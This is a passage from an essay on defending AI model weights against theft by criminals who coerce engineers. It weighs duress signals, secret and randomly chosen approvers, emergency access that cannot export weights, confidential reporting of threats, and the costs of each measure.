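Arrests also do little to recover stolen weights. Police who catch bank robbers an hour after the crime may recover much of the money. If they catch the engineer's captors an hour after the copying ends, they may find a drive, but they can't know how many other copies exist. Cameras, logs and silent alarms are therefore much less useful to an AI company than to a bank, unless a delay or an egress limit keeps the copying from finishing before help arrives. These measures may still help to rescue the family.

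Weights do have two security advantages over cash. First, half of a model's file may be worth far less than half as much as the whole file, though RAND warns that partial copies can be useful. Second, a bank has to hand out cash every day, but an AI company probably seldom needs to send readable weights outside its own and its partners' systems, so its checks can be much slower.

A stolen model could also harm many people outside the company, so an AI company has a stronger reason than a bank to adopt a refusal rule, despite the danger to the family. This is a good argument for designs under which nobody can comply.

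### Engineers at home and approvers' names

An engineer who works from home would find it hard to signal for help, because her captors can sit beside her, watch her screen and listen to the approver's call. Her security key could have a duress code that tells the system to hold back the export, but the delay would give her away unless every genuine export waits in the same queue.

A safer rule would allow exports only from a secure office. Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from the areas where staff can reach the protected network. The ban would stop a gang from directing the engineer by phone, as the Belfast gang directed Ward, or from listening while she told a colleague what was happening. But she would have to leave the room to take a video call from the approver, and her family couldn't reach her there in an ordinary emergency.

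The company can make approvers harder to find by keeping their names off the request screen and out of shared calendars, and by keeping their role out of public job titles. Investigators still need a record of who approved what, but few other people do. This secrecy weakens as staff talk and remember who approved their last request. It matters less if the company picks each approver at random and late in the process.

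### Emergency access

Many companies give some engineers emergency access that skips the usual approvals, so that one person can fix a failure at night. If that access also allows exporting model weights, a gang can force the engineer to declare an emergency and export them without a second person's approval.

The US government guidance that Thiergart and colleagues reproduce advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation when public safety requires an immediate response. This advice makes sense for shutting down a system, but it is hard to think of an emergency that requires sending out a readable copy of a model. If a data centre burns down, for example, the company can restore an encrypted backup elsewhere. Emergency access can therefore let one person stop a transfer, isolate a server or restart a service without letting anyone release weights.

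Standing access can let someone bypass an approver in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Automated accounts matter because a coerced engineer may be able to run a program through one. In 2025 Anthropic also planned to reduce exceptions to and bypasses of its security controls, but it did not specify whether any affected the two-person rule.

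### Helping a threatened employee to report early

A threat that lasts for months gives the engineer many chances to ask for help. If she has a 5% chance of reporting it each month, there is a 26% chance that she will have done so within six months. If the company can raise the monthly chance to 20%, that becomes 74%. (These figures are also invented.)

RAND recommends training employees and contractors in how to report incidents. Someone whose parents are in danger also needs a contact outside her own management who can be reached at night, already knows which police unit to call, and can arrange protection for relatives.

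Vetting can discourage people from reporting threats, because an engineer who reports a threat against her parents reveals the kind of pressure that vetting is meant to detect. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated, so many of them probably have family abroad. The article opposes excluding them, but recommends the most rigorous scrutiny, including for foreign influence and financial vulnerability, for the few who can move raw weights.

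The company should therefore promise an employee that if she reports coercion, she will keep her job and the report will not affect her pay or her chance of returning to the same work. It will still have to suspend her access quickly, which also protects her if the attackers accept that she can no longer help them. But a sudden suspension could reveal to them that she has reported the coercion. If everyone with export rights loses them for a few random weeks each year, the company can suspend hers without revealing that she made a report.

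### What is in use, and what it costs

The table separates what Anthropic has deployed, what others have proposed, and what is only inferred from banks, alarms and the earlier arithmetic.

| Measure | Status | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Second employee approves access to weights | In use at Anthropic | Waiting for a colleague |
| Egress limit | In use at Anthropic, which called it preliminary in 2025 | Less room for legitimate traffic |
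| Computing clusters block outbound traffic by default | In use at Anthropic | Work to approve each exception |
| Approver drawn at random | Inference from the arithmetic of vaults | Approvers who know less about the project |
| Call-back from another site | Inference from remote release at banks | Staff on call at a second site |
| Delay with notice and veto | RAND proposes a wait for changes to access-control code; using it for exports is an inference | Slower exports |
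| No readable export | Proposed by Thiergart and colleagues; current chips fall short | New hardware and slower research |
| Duress signals for remote staff, and private approver names | Inference from alarm systems and the Belfast rota | Training and false alarms |
| Emergency access that cannot export | Inference | Slower recovery from some failures |
| Confidential early reporting | RAND recommends training in reporting; the protections for threatened staff are an inference | Support staff, and cover for suspended engineers |

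Some of the deployed measures came from a large security effort that Anthropic began in April 2026. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. The measures in the table took only part of that effort.

Everyday delays can also add up. If 50 researchers each request access to weights twice a week and wait half an hour each time, the company loses 50 hours a week, more than one full-time job. But a two-day delay on each export does little harm if the company exports a model only ten times a year. The strictest rules should therefore apply to exports, with lighter ones for research inside the secure system. The level 5 draft is stricter and would restrict research too. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limits on transfers might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant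 sites.

Absent approvers can cause outages. Suppose a night-time repair needs approval from any one custodian, and each custodian is unreachable 30% of the time at night. With two custodians, about one request in 11 would come when neither can be reached. Having four would reduce that to about one in 120, but the company would then have four families to protect instead of two.

As with a bank's time lock, the greatest danger is that hostages will be hurt because the gang doesn't know how the system works. A gang that expects the model by Monday evening may think "it needs 40 days" is a lie and hurt someone to speed it up. A company with such a limit should say on a public web page that no employee can export a model alone or quickly, so that an engineer can show the page to her captors. It can keep the exact limit, the approvers' names and the monitoring secret. A gang that believes the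 page might still kidnap someone for ransom, as happened to Ledger's co-founder, but the company could then bargain with money, which it can afford to lose.
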